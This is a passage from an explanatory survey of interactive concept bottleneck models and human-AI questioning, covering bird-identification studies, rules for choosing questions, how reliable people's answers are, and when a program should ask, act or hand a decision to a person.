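The bird systems keep the vision program's output separate from the person's answers until Bayes' rule combines them. In a concept bottleneck model, the program and the person use the same list of attributes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two stages. The first predicts each attribute, such as wing colour or beak shape, from the image, and the second predicts the label from those attributes alone. When a person corrects an attribute, as with the missed chest stripes in Bogani and colleagues' illustration, the second stage recalculates the label.

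Developers can train the two stages in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's predictions, including the errors. In joint training, both stages learn together, and a weight sets how much attribute errors count relative to label errors. Of the three, joint training had the lowest error rate on birds before any correction, at 19.9% compared with 24.0% for independent training. An ordinary network without the bottleneck had an error rate of 17.5%. Independent training did better once someone had corrected the attributes, since its second stage had learned from correct ones.

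Corrections don't always help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model to grade knee X-rays with very little weight on attribute errors, correcting its attributes made the grades slightly worse. The model's "bone spur" entry no longer corresponded to actual bone spurs, so the true value was the wrong input for the second stage. In a properly trained model, correcting just two attributes cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

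In all these tests, the corrections came from the dataset instead of a person. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason and because of how they cleaned the data. If most crows in the collection had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. The corrections therefore described the species rather than the bird in the photograph, and a long enough list of them nearly identifies the species.

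Koh and colleagues corrected the X-ray attributes in a fixed order and the bird attributes in a random one. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose a different order for each image. Their rule gives every attribute a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\, U_i + \beta\, I_i - \gamma\, q_i$$

$U_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for attribute $i$. $I_i$ is the attribute's influence, meaning how much learning its value is expected to change the probability of the current top label. $q_i$ is the cost of asking about it. The researchers rescaled all three and tuned the weights on a separate set of images.

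An attribute is worth asking about when the model is uncertain of it and the answer would influence the choice of species. If the model is unsure of the bill colour but the leading species all have the same colour bill, the answer won't help. Nor will it help to ask about an attribute that separates the species perfectly but is already plain to see in the photograph. On the bird data, uncertainty and influence each did better than a fixed order, and combining them did better than using either alone. Expected information gain captures both in one number, without weights to tune.

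Chauhan and colleagues tested their rule on bird images, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. In the abstract, they report gains of 5 to 10% over competitive methods with five questions, but in the results section they claim 20 to 25% over any fixed order. They don't reconcile these figures, and the lower one is safer to quote. For chest X-rays, they set higher costs for findings that only a radiologist can identify, and accounting for these costs gave better results for the same total cost.

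These answers also came from the datasets, and a real user might not have been able to give them. In one bird photograph, the rule selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The model was reasonably uncertain about both, but a person looking at the same photograph couldn't see them either. The dataset contained the answers because its attributes were recorded by species. A real user might know them from watching the bird fly, and otherwise would have to say "not visible", as people could in Yu and colleagues' system.

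Simulated answers remain common. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, tests corrections by copying true values from the dataset. A separate, smaller set of studies has people make the corrections.

### Where the method falls short

All these systems choose the question that looks best now, without planning the ones after it. In the worked example, suppose the person will only spend 12 seconds answering. Using the gain-per-second rule, the program asks about the chest first, which leaves 8 seconds, too few for the yellow patch. It ends with an expected gain of 0.28 bits instead of a possible 0.56.

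Planning a whole sequence of questions in advance is hard because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. Chauhan and colleagues compared their rule with a reinforcement learning system that learns a questioning strategy over many rounds. The system did slightly better than their rule on knee X-rays after the first few questions, but it did no better than random questions on chest X-rays and needed much more data. On this evidence, looking only one question ahead is a reasonable compromise.

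Asking about the attribute with the highest expected information gain doesn't always give the best accuracy, even when planning only one question ahead. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared this method with the simpler rule of asking about the attribute whose probability is closest to 50%. With one type of concept bottleneck model, accuracy on birds after five answers was 84.4% using expected information gain and 87.9% using the simpler rule. On photographs of everyday objects, expected information gain did better, with 78.7% against 71.4%. Random questions gave the lowest accuracy in both cases. Expected information gain is calculated from a model's estimated probabilities, so errors in those estimates can lead to a poor choice of question.

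Attributes also tend to occur together. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat, but a standard concept bottleneck model predicts each attribute separately, so correcting the crown leaves the throat prediction unchanged. The older bird systems avoid this problem because a "yes" to the black crown raises the probability of black-crowned species, and so of a black throat.

Park restored the connection by grouping birds into "latent classes", which are recurring combinations of attributes that the model learns from the data. One class consisted of uniformly black birds and included blackbirds, a crow and a grackle. A correction shifts probability towards the classes that fit it, by Bayes' rule, and so changes the predictions for every other attribute. After five corrections on the bird data, this model's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 96.9%, while that of a standard model, which treats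 attributes as independent, rose from 67.3% to 76.8%. The answers in Park's tests were again perfect ones from the cleaned dataset, so 96.9% is better evidence of how well the model spreads information than of how accurate it would be with a birdwatcher answering. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses the same problem with a covariance matrix, which records how attributes vary together.

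Park also simulated users who got 20% of answers wrong. Averaged over the whole series of questions, the model's accuracy was 82.3% when it treated every answer as correct and 93.7% when it allowed for errors. The simulated mistakes were independent of one another, which made them easier to correct than real ones.

A person's mistakes can share a cause. In evening light, for example, someone may see both a bird's chest and its belly as brown when neither is. Suppose two groups of species are equally likely and each answer is 80% reliable. Two answers that agree should raise the probability of the group they favour to 94% if their errors are independent, but only to 80% if the second answer is wrong whenever the first is. The Bayesian update in the bird systems multiplies the answers' probabilities as if the answers were independent once the species is known, so it would report 94% in both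 cases. Yu and colleagues concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold in a real conversation. A blurred photograph causes a similar problem when it misleads both the vision program and the person.

The list of attributes is fixed. Branson and colleagues took theirs from a birding website, and they did not settle how to find good attributes in fields without such guides. A list can also be too coarse. Their vision program identified 43.4% of birds correctly when it used only the 312 attributes, and 53.4% when it learned each species directly.

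Newer models loosen this restriction by using ordinary language. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the second stage of a concept bottleneck model with a language model, so users can make corrections in more flexible ways. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the attribute list with a written caption of the image. For the 20 classes that the model confused most often, adding one true characteristic to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. But the researchers picked the characteristic by looking up the correct class, which a real user wouldn't know.

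### What better vision changes

The bird systems rely on people recognising visual attributes better than the program does, and that advantage has shrunk. Park's model predicts 96% of the bird attributes correctly by itself, although this figure overstates its ability because most birds lack most of the attributes on the list. General-purpose models that handle both images and text are also fairly good at recognising attributes. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with about a million questions and found them relatively strong at perceiving appearance but weaker at naming exact categories. They also did worse than specialised programs. Newer models have come out since the June 2026 study, so the gap may have narrowed.

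If a vision program can see the chest clearly, asking about stripes wastes the person's time. The expected gain from the question falls automatically as the program becomes more certain, so the method doesn't have to change. Questions about things the photograph doesn't show remain useful.

Location is a good attribute to ask about. In *FieldGuideRAG*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model compare a photograph with stored pictures of lookalike species. Adding text descriptions of the species helped little, but adding information about where each species lives raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points on photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. The photographer usually knows where they took the picture, so if the file doesn't record the location, the AI can get it with one question. Behaviour, habitat and song are good candidates too. Branson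 and colleagues had already suggested adding questions about behaviour and habitat, and noted that even expert birders can't identify every species from a single photograph.

*FieldGuideRAG* also addresses a gap in the older systems, which have to divide their probability among the species on their lists. If the bird's species isn't listed, more questions will only make the program more confident in a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues' comparison scores can help detect that a species is missing.

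Models can now also write their own questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) has them ask what a user means when a request about an image is ambiguous. They are no longer limited to a fixed list, but a new question has no record of past answers, which the response model depends on. The program therefore has to estimate from the question's wording how often people will get it wrong, as Yu and colleagues' text model did for questions with too few answers.

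## How people answer, and what wrong answers do

The response model in the bird programs captures how often people give wrong answers about a bird's chest or bill, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. Someone who can't see the chest needs a way to say so, while someone who doesn't know what colour "buff" is needs a definition or a picture.

### Why people get attributes wrong

Sometimes the attribute can't be seen because the bird is facing away or a branch covers its tail. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) recruited 89 people online to describe two photographs each from the bird collection. Each person went through 28 features for each photograph, such as wing colour and tail shape, which produced 4,984 answers. They picked every plausible option and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. Someone who can't see a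 wing should spread the probability over several shapes, but in one published example the probabilities given for a hidden wing are badly off.

Unfamiliar words caused other mistakes. People rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when the bird was buff.

Most people's stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, though the many correct zeros for rare options, such as purple, make the match look closer. People gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and their most common figures were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suspect that people were saving effort, since dragging one bar to the top is easier than weighing orange against red. The study may also make people look worse than they are. AI models had misidentified about half the photographs, and the reference answers were averages for each species, so someone who accurately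 described an unusual bird could count as wrong.

Even familiar words can cover different things. *Community-Guided Learning* (Peebles, Lu and colleagues) gives the example of phone users who label both a meal at home and a meal in a restaurant as "dinner", although the phone's sensors pick up very different signals.

Some attributes have no agreed answer. Two researchers on Bogani and colleagues' team separately labelled the test material for their experiments before analysing the results. They agreed on 90% of the attributes of sparrows but only 74% of the attributes of emails, which included "operational tone" and "time pressure". Both worked from the same written definitions, so more careful users would probably disagree too. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) looked at the ten datasets that researchers use most for concept bottleneck models and marked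 eight as having subjective attributes.

People can also correctly answer a different question from the one the model needs answered. Bogani and colleagues trained their sparrow program on the bird collection's attributes, then reworded them for participants, changing "brown crown" to "crested head" and "yellow nape" to "yellow eyebrow". They call these changes slight, but the first replaces a colour with a tuft of feathers. Someone who correctly sees no crest might switch off a box that the program had learned to associate with brown feathers.

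Finally, some people don't pay attention. Streams of questions tire people, and an unfamiliar subject may also make them careless. Of the 551 people Bogani and colleagues recruited for the sparrow experiment, 196 failed at least one attention check. In the email experiment, the researchers excluded only 38 of 401 people for any reason.

### How the wording changes the answer

When a robot asks a passer-by for help, that person may not know what the robot is doing or what kind of answer it can use. In *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) examined how adding different kinds of information to a question improves the accuracy of people's answers, according to Cakmak and Thomaz.

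In two later experiments, the same group compared four kinds of information: the context around the robot, its predicted answer, its uncertainty about that prediction, and feedback about the sensors behind it. In one experiment, a toy robot asked about the shapes of blocks, and in the other, a mobile robot asked about its location. A hidden operator controlled both robots. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments. It also did better than the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best, which is a good reason to test questions on people before relying on them. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010) describes two more studies of similar elements, including a request for feedback from the person.

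Including the predicted answer in a question, as in "I think the chest is striped. Is it?", makes clear what information the program needs, but it might also push people towards "yes".

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether robots' false suggestions affect people's answers. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that weren't in a scene and asked witnesses about them later. This misinformation cut the accuracy of witnesses' recall by 40% when the interviewer was human, but had no effect when a small humanoid robot delivered the same script. In a podcast story, Bard covers an experiment in which robots sometimes suggested wrong answers to very easy questions. Adults resisted the suggestions, but 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

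Neither result shows that an identification program can safely suggest answers. Adults don't need a robot's help with a very easy question, but someone struggling to identify a sparrow may welcome it. A neutral question is safer when the program needs independent evidence, because an answer that merely repeats the program's guess adds none.

People vary their wording according to the answer they expect. Of the questions Cakmak and Thomaz's learners asked, 81% were yes-or-no questions. "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" is neutral, while "I turn it clockwise, right?" shows that the speaker expects a yes. On average, a learner also used the objects on the table in 62% of their questions, for instance by holding a block at the angle in question. A program can do something similar by marking the relevant part of a photograph. Bogani and colleagues did this in their instructions, with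 a picture showing which area of the bird each attribute referred to.

### What "not sure" is worth

Suppose a program gives a bird in a photo an 80% probability of being a Savannah sparrow and a 20% probability of being a Le Conte's sparrow, and that only the Savannah sparrow has a striped chest. The photographer can't see the chest well and answers that it has no stripes. How much the program should change its probabilities depends on how reliable that answer is.

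| How the program treats "no stripes" | Savannah sparrow afterwards |
|---|---|
| As certain | 0% |
| As 95% reliable ("definitely") | 17% |
| As 80% reliable ("probably") | 50% |
| As 60% reliable ("guessing") | 73% |
| As "not visible" | 80% |

These reliabilities are invented, but the calculation is the same Bayesian update that the bird systems use. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", the photographer's guess looks like a confident answer, and the program may switch to the wrong species. With a "not visible" option, the program loses only the time spent asking and can move on to the bill. The probabilities should not change as long as the chest is equally likely to be out of view for both species.

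In a concept bottleneck model, a person's correction normally replaces the model's own estimate of the attribute. Entering "not sure" as 50% would therefore discard useful information if, for example, the model is 90% confident that stripes are present and the person can't tell. A better design keeps the model's estimate whenever the person is unsure.

Different kinds of missing value also need different treatment. Skirzyński and colleagues note that missing values in the bird collection include "not visible", while those in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, include "not mentioned". An unmentioned finding may be absent, or the radiologist may not have thought it worth recording. In their own tests, Collins and colleagues entered uncertain X-ray findings as 0.5 and unknown ones as 0, which treats unmentioned findings as absent.

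Collins and colleagues then measured how uncertain corrections affect a model's performance. They used the X-rays and some artificial images in which the task was to add up handwritten digits, and added controlled amounts of uncertainty to the true attribute values. Models trained only on values marked as fully certain benefited much less from these corrections, and the loss grew as the uncertainty increased. Some loss is unavoidable, because an uncertain answer contains less information. But training the models on uncertain values recovered part of it, so some of the loss had come from how the models handled uncertainty. Training with too much uncertainty made them worse again.

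Letting people answer "probably" doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone has to turn the word into a number. The workers who described the original bird collection marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice could greatly change a model's accuracy. It's also unclear what the doubt applies to. Someone who says a bill is "probably" dagger-shaped may be certain that it isn't rounded and unsure only which of two pointed shapes it is. Models did worse when the researchers spread the doubt over every shape.

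The sliding bars avoid this ambiguity, but they take more time, and the answers still weren't safe to use. When Collins and colleagues gave models the 89 people's answers, some answers corrected a wrong identification and others turned a right one into a wrong one. This happened even when the researchers picked the attributes using knowledge of the correct species, which no real system would have.

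A simpler way to express doubt may be good enough. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) compared three ways for people to tell a robot where an object might be: entering precise information, painting a heat map, or ranking the possible places. Ranking was easier and quicker than precise entry, and painting was the least accurate. For birds, this would mean asking people to rank the possible colours by likelihood instead of giving percentages.

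The damage from a wrong answer also depends on how the system combines answers. Rules that require every condition to hold are as fragile as a program that treats each answer as certain. Skirzyński and colleagues use the example of a program that checks Sudoku boards, where a board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are. If each check is independently wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

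$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27}$$

An error rate of 1% per check would reject 24% of valid boards, and 5% would reject 75%. The example concerns a program's own errors, but the arithmetic is the same if a person supplies the 27 answers.

Wrong labels in the training data can harm a model before it ever asks a user a question. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that wrong attribute labels cut models' performance by up to 25% in some cases. A user may then have to correct errors that the model learned from earlier people's answers.

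### When people correct the attributes themselves

Most of the tests in the previous section filled in correct attributes automatically. Bogani and colleagues instead ran two experiments in which people could inspect and change a model's attributes. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Both counts exclude people who failed attention checks or kept leaving the page.

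Everyone judged ten items and got no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of four levels of support. One group had no AI help, and another saw only the model's label. A third also saw six attributes, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if not. The last group could click on an attribute to change it and see whether the model's label changed. The model was right on eight of the ten items, and the researchers warned participants that it could make mistakes.

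| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed attributes | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and changeable attributes | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, all three kinds of AI support beat no support, and they did not differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw attributes did significantly better than the unaided group, and neither did significantly better than the label-only group. Both attribute groups were slightly more accurate than the model's 80%, which would count as complementary performance, but the analysis did not compare the groups with the model.

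The sparrow results may understate the benefit of AI support. Of the 196 people who failed attention checks, 130 were in the unaided group, so the unaided people who remained were more heavily selected than people in the other groups.

The two items that the model got wrong are the best test of whether attributes help people catch mistakes. With emails, people who saw fixed attributes got 68% of these right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This difference was barely significant, and the group that could change the attributes showed no significant advantage. With sparrows, all three supported groups did worse than the unaided group when the model was wrong, although none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The overall gain with sparrows came from people accepting the model's advice when it was right.

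People were more likely to change an attribute when the model had it wrong. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the attributes that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The corrections were therefore informative, but people left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected. About a third of the people who could change attributes never did.

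Changing an attribute was associated with better decisions only for sparrows. People classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one attribute and 79% when they had changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed an attribute, the group that could change attributes classified 86% of sparrows correctly, significantly more than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

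That last comparison is weak because it removes the less engaged people from only one group, which undoes the random assignment. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not produce a comparable gain with emails, so engagement can't be the whole explanation. But engagement could easily matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails, which most people already know how to judge. The 88% figure is somewhat stronger evidence, because the pattern also held among people who changed attributes on some birds and not on others. But these people may have made changes mainly when the photograph was easy to interpret.

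Bogani and colleagues conclude that correcting attributes helps when people find the task hard, can easily identify the attributes, and use the feature. Their supplementary figures suggest that the model's accuracy must also have room to improve. Given the recorded attributes for every test email, the model would be about 93% accurate, hardly better than the 92.3% it reached with the attributes it predicted itself, so even perfect corrections could barely have improved its labels. For sparrows, perfect attributes would raise accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. The 100% is generous because the bird collection records these attributes by species, but the possible gain is still much larger than for emails.

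In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who saw fixed attributes also seemed less likely to accept a correct label as the number of attribute errors rose. People who could change the attributes showed no such drop. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the effect was small, and no photograph had more than two errors.

The instructions in these experiments invited people to adjust any attribute they disagreed with, but the program never asked about a specific one. The results are therefore evidence about the quality of the answers people volunteer, and can't show whether choosing the question well would have helped. An untouched box is also ambiguous, because the person may have agreed with it or never looked at it. A direct question would distinguish the two, and might get answers from the third of participants who changed nothing.

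### Experts and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a similar gap between better attributes and better decisions. They ran one study with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, and another with 104 people who played the card game blackjack. Both groups worked with a concept bottleneck model, and people who could correct it did so by moving sliders between "not present" and "present".

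The dermatology participants each judged ten photographs of either malignant melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. All twelve could correct the model's attributes, and seven did. Those seven averaged 78.6% accuracy and the other five 78.0%, but the group is too small for that difference to mean anything. Both figures are above the model's 70% on the same photographs, but the study didn't test the experts without the model, so they might have done as well alone.

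The experts' decisions matched the model's original label 66% of the time on photographs where they made corrections, compared with 82% on the others. Furby and colleagues argue that making corrections helped people adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But people may simply use the sliders when they already disagree with the label.

In the blackjack study, 52 of the 104 players could correct the model's reading of the cards, and 23 did. Half of all players had a model that chose the best move 99% of the time. The others' model did so 81% of the time, because it had been trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Seeing the attributes improved players' accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042). Making corrections had no significant effect overall.

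The results within the groups fit the idea that corrections help more when the model has more room to improve. Among players who had sliders and no other aids, those with the weaker model chose the right move 84% of the time if they used the sliders and 76% if they didn't. With the stronger model, the figures were 84% and 87%. This is only a hint, because each group had just 13 players before it was split by slider use, and players chose whether to make corrections.

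Corrections usually made the experts' attributes at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not improve correspondingly. Only 14 of the 93 changes in the dermatology study altered the model's label, and only 29 of 243 did in the blackjack study. People corrected what looked wrong to them, which often wasn't what the model's decision depended on. The rules for choosing questions in the previous section address this weakness by favouring attributes whose value would change the label. Neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues tested such a rule with people.

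Many of the changes weren't meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the experts' 93 changes and 160 of the card players' 243 as adjustments, in which people tried intermediate values or moved the same slider more than once, often to see how the model would react. A program that recorded every movement as a report about the skin or the cards would collect false answers from people who were only testing the model.

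## Deciding whether to ask, act or hand over

Answering a question takes the person time, and the answer may be wrong, so a program has to decide whether to ask before it chooses what to ask. It could instead act on its best guess, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person. The bird program that lost half a point for every question learned a rule for this, but only for naming birds.

### LookOut's three options

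*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out 12 general principles, developed for office software, and several concern the decision to ask. A program should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting. It should ask the user when the answer would settle an important doubt, but weigh this against the risk of bothering them needlessly. It should also limit the harm from bad guesses, for instance by being easy to dismiss, and when unsure it should do less but do it correctly.

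His test program, LookOut, read the emails a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the probability was high, LookOut drafted an appointment for the user to check. When it was moderate, LookOut asked whether the user wanted one, and when it was low, LookOut did nothing. If the message didn't make the day clear, the program opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing the day.

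Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$ of scheduling something. Each option $x$ (act, ask or do nothing) has one utility if the user has that goal and another if not, so its expected utility is

$$EU(x) = p\,u(x, G) + (1-p)\,u(x, \neg G)$$

The program should act when

$$EU(\text{act}) > EU(\text{ask}) \quad \text{and} \quad EU(\text{act}) > EU(\text{nothing})$$

and ask when

$$EU(\text{ask}) > EU(\text{act}) \quad \text{and} \quad EU(\text{ask}) > EU(\text{nothing})$$

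The expected utilities of doing nothing, asking and acting each change linearly with $p$, the probability that the person wants the appointment. An unwanted appointment usually annoys people more than an unwanted question, but someone who wants the appointment would rather not be asked first. The lines therefore cross at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

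The thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in something else, because an unwanted appointment then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing is worse. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set both thresholds directly.

### How the threshold for acting moves

Suppose an email proposes meeting "on Thursday". The program is sure that the user wants an appointment, but not whether the sender means this week or next. Booking the right day is worth 10, booking the wrong day costs 20, and doing nothing is worth 0. A question costs 2, and the user always answers it correctly. If $p$ is now the program's confidence in its best guess, acting pays

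$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$$

Asking has a value of 10 − 2 = 8 however confident the program is, because the program always books the right day after asking. It should act without asking only when $30p - 20 > 8$, which means $p$ must be above about 0.93. At 90% confidence, acting has an average value of 7, so the program should still ask. If the question subtracts 5 instead of 2, asking has a value of 5 and the threshold falls to about 0.83.

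With reliable answers, and as long as asking beats doing nothing, the rule is to ask when

$$(1-p)(R+L) > c$$

where $R$ is the value of a right action, $L$ is the loss from a wrong one and $c$ is the cost of the question. The left side is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the difference between being right and being wrong.

| Change to the example | Asking pays | Act when confidence is above |
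|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.93 |
| The question costs 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| A wrong action costs 2 | 8 | 0.83 |
| A wrong action costs 100 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 90% of answers are right | 5 | 0.83 |
| 80% of answers are right | 2 | 0.73 |

The program might lose 2 for a mistake that the user can undo with one click, and 100 for one that nobody can undo, such as missing a job interview. In the last two rows, the program follows the answer, gaining 10 if it's right and losing 20 if it's wrong. When fewer than about 73% of answers are right, following them is worse than doing nothing. A program that weighed the answer against its own estimate, as the bird systems do, would do slightly better. With 90% reliable answers and two possible days, its threshold would be 0.84 instead of 0.83.

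Irreversible mistakes and unreliable answers are worse together. If choosing the wrong day counts as a loss of 100 and 90% of answers are right, a program that asks and follows the answer loses 3 on average. It should leave the calendar alone unless its own confidence is above 0.91.

LookOut usually asked whether the user wanted an appointment at all, and a "no" only prevents a mistake. With the original numbers, asking therefore has an expected value of $10p - 2$. The program should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is higher. If the penalty for asking is 5 instead of 2, the program should ask only when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the penalty is above about 6.7, it should never ask.

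### Newer versions of the rule

Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer its value of information. It differs from the expected information gain that the bird systems use, because an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the program should do. Learning which of two rooms a meeting is in could provide a full bit of information, but it's worthless if the user only wants the meeting on the right day in the calendar.

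*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Before asking a question, the agent considers the possible answers and estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, if it had one. It subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In one test, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. An agent that asks until it reaches a fixed level of confidence doesn't account for that difference unless someone retunes the level for each task. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

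Whether a question is worthwhile also depends on whether the user can correct the result later, as LookOut's users could by editing the appointments it drafted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that takes later corrections into account. A correction gives the program the same information as an answer, but the user only has to make one when the program guesses wrong. In a test with ambiguous questions where users could make corrections, REVOIR needed fewer clarifying questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

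In another test, REVOIR planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR also did about six points better than a program that always asked. Without those examples, it only matched that program, though it asked a small fraction of the questions. Language models played the users in both tests, so no person was interrupted and the penalty for asking was a number in a formula.

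### What an interruption costs

The same question can cost a person more at some moments than at others. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, estimated the cost from signs such as typing, switching between programs, nearby conversation and calendar entries. Their formula for the expected cost of interruption is

$$ECI = \sum_j p(A_j \mid E)\, u(D_i, A_j)$$

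where $p(A_j \mid E)$ is the probability that the person is in attentional state $A_j$, given the evidence $E$, and $u(D_i, A_j)$ is the cost of interruption $D_i$ in that state. They measured the cost as the amount that people said they would pay to avoid the interruption. Suppose someone would pay $2 to avoid a question while concentrating and 10 cents while idle. If there is a 70% chance that they're concentrating, the expected cost is $1.43.

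Programs can make their interruptions less disruptive by waiting for a pause. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that, over five days, made 229 unrequested suggestions for improving their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at natural breaks, such as after saving a finished piece of work to the project's history, and dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because some mid-task suggestions appeared just after the programmer had rejected an AI edit, when they may not have wanted another AI suggestion.

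*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found that breaks between tasks were generally the best time to intervene. Of 398 interventions by a programming assistant, 53% led people to engage, 35% got no response and 12% disrupted their work.

But a break that suits the person may come too late for the task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave AI agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at set points in the work. In one set of tasks, when the instructions left the goal unclear, agents that received clarification 10% of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance fell to 50% when clarification came at 30%, and to 39% when it came at 70%, which was no better than with no clarification (40%).

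Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less but stayed useful for longer. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when they got it early, 36% when they got it halfway through, and 33% when they never got it. The samples were small, but the results suggest that an agent that doesn't know the goal should ask early, even if this interrupts the person at a bad moment.

An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one busy person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for answering and for delay. In their example, an agent is buying something for a manager and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. If the agent still has prices to work out, it can be better to ask at once and work them out while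 waiting. If it has nothing else to do, it may be better to search the records first. In the mathematics, they assume that the manager's answers are always correct.

When several questions are waiting, the best one to answer first depends on all the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each task separately always identifies it. For example, an urgent question may be able to wait if the agent asking it will probably find the answer in the records. Meanwhile, the person can answer a question that no agent could settle alone.

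### Handing over the decision

When a program asks a question, it usually still makes the choice or carries out the action itself. It can also hand the decision, or the whole step, to the person. In the calendar example with the job interview, a program that followed a hurried answer that was 90% reliable lost 3 on average. If the user instead checks the details and books the appointment personally, they might be right 99% of the time and spend time worth 6. Handing over would gain about 3 on average, which is better than following the hurried answer or doing nothing.

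Researchers describe how people and machines divide a task in terms of levels of automation, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as the amount of control or authority a system has over a given function. LookOut could run at several levels. In manual mode, it waited for the user to click its icon, though it could display a red check mark when it would otherwise have stepped in. In its automated modes, it asked or acted without waiting for a click.

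Critics object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. Defenders reply that a system can change level during a task, and that the scales give a precise meaning to vague terms such as "semi-autonomous".

Research on these levels gives a reason to be careful about handing over. More automation improves results while everything works, but it also makes people more dependent on it, so results can be worse when it fails. The National Academies call this the "lumberjack effect". People who have left a task to a machine stop following the task closely and may lose the skills to do it themselves. The 99% in the calendar example depends on the user knowing what is going on. Someone who has let the program manage their calendar for a year may do much worse.

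In adaptive automation, the system decides when to change the level of automation. For example, a US Air Force system takes over a fighter aircraft's controls when it detects an imminent crash into the ground. In adaptable automation, the person decides, as LookOut's users did by setting their own thresholds. In the few studies that compare the two, adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and people's preferences. But people may be too busy to change the level when they most need to.

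### A robot that negotiates

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, describe MICoBot, a household robot that negotiates with a person over who does each step of a task. Either side can start the conversation or turn down a proposal. For each remaining step, the robot compares two costs:

$$\text{robot: } T_R \qquad \text{person: } \frac{\alpha\, T_H}{p_H}$$

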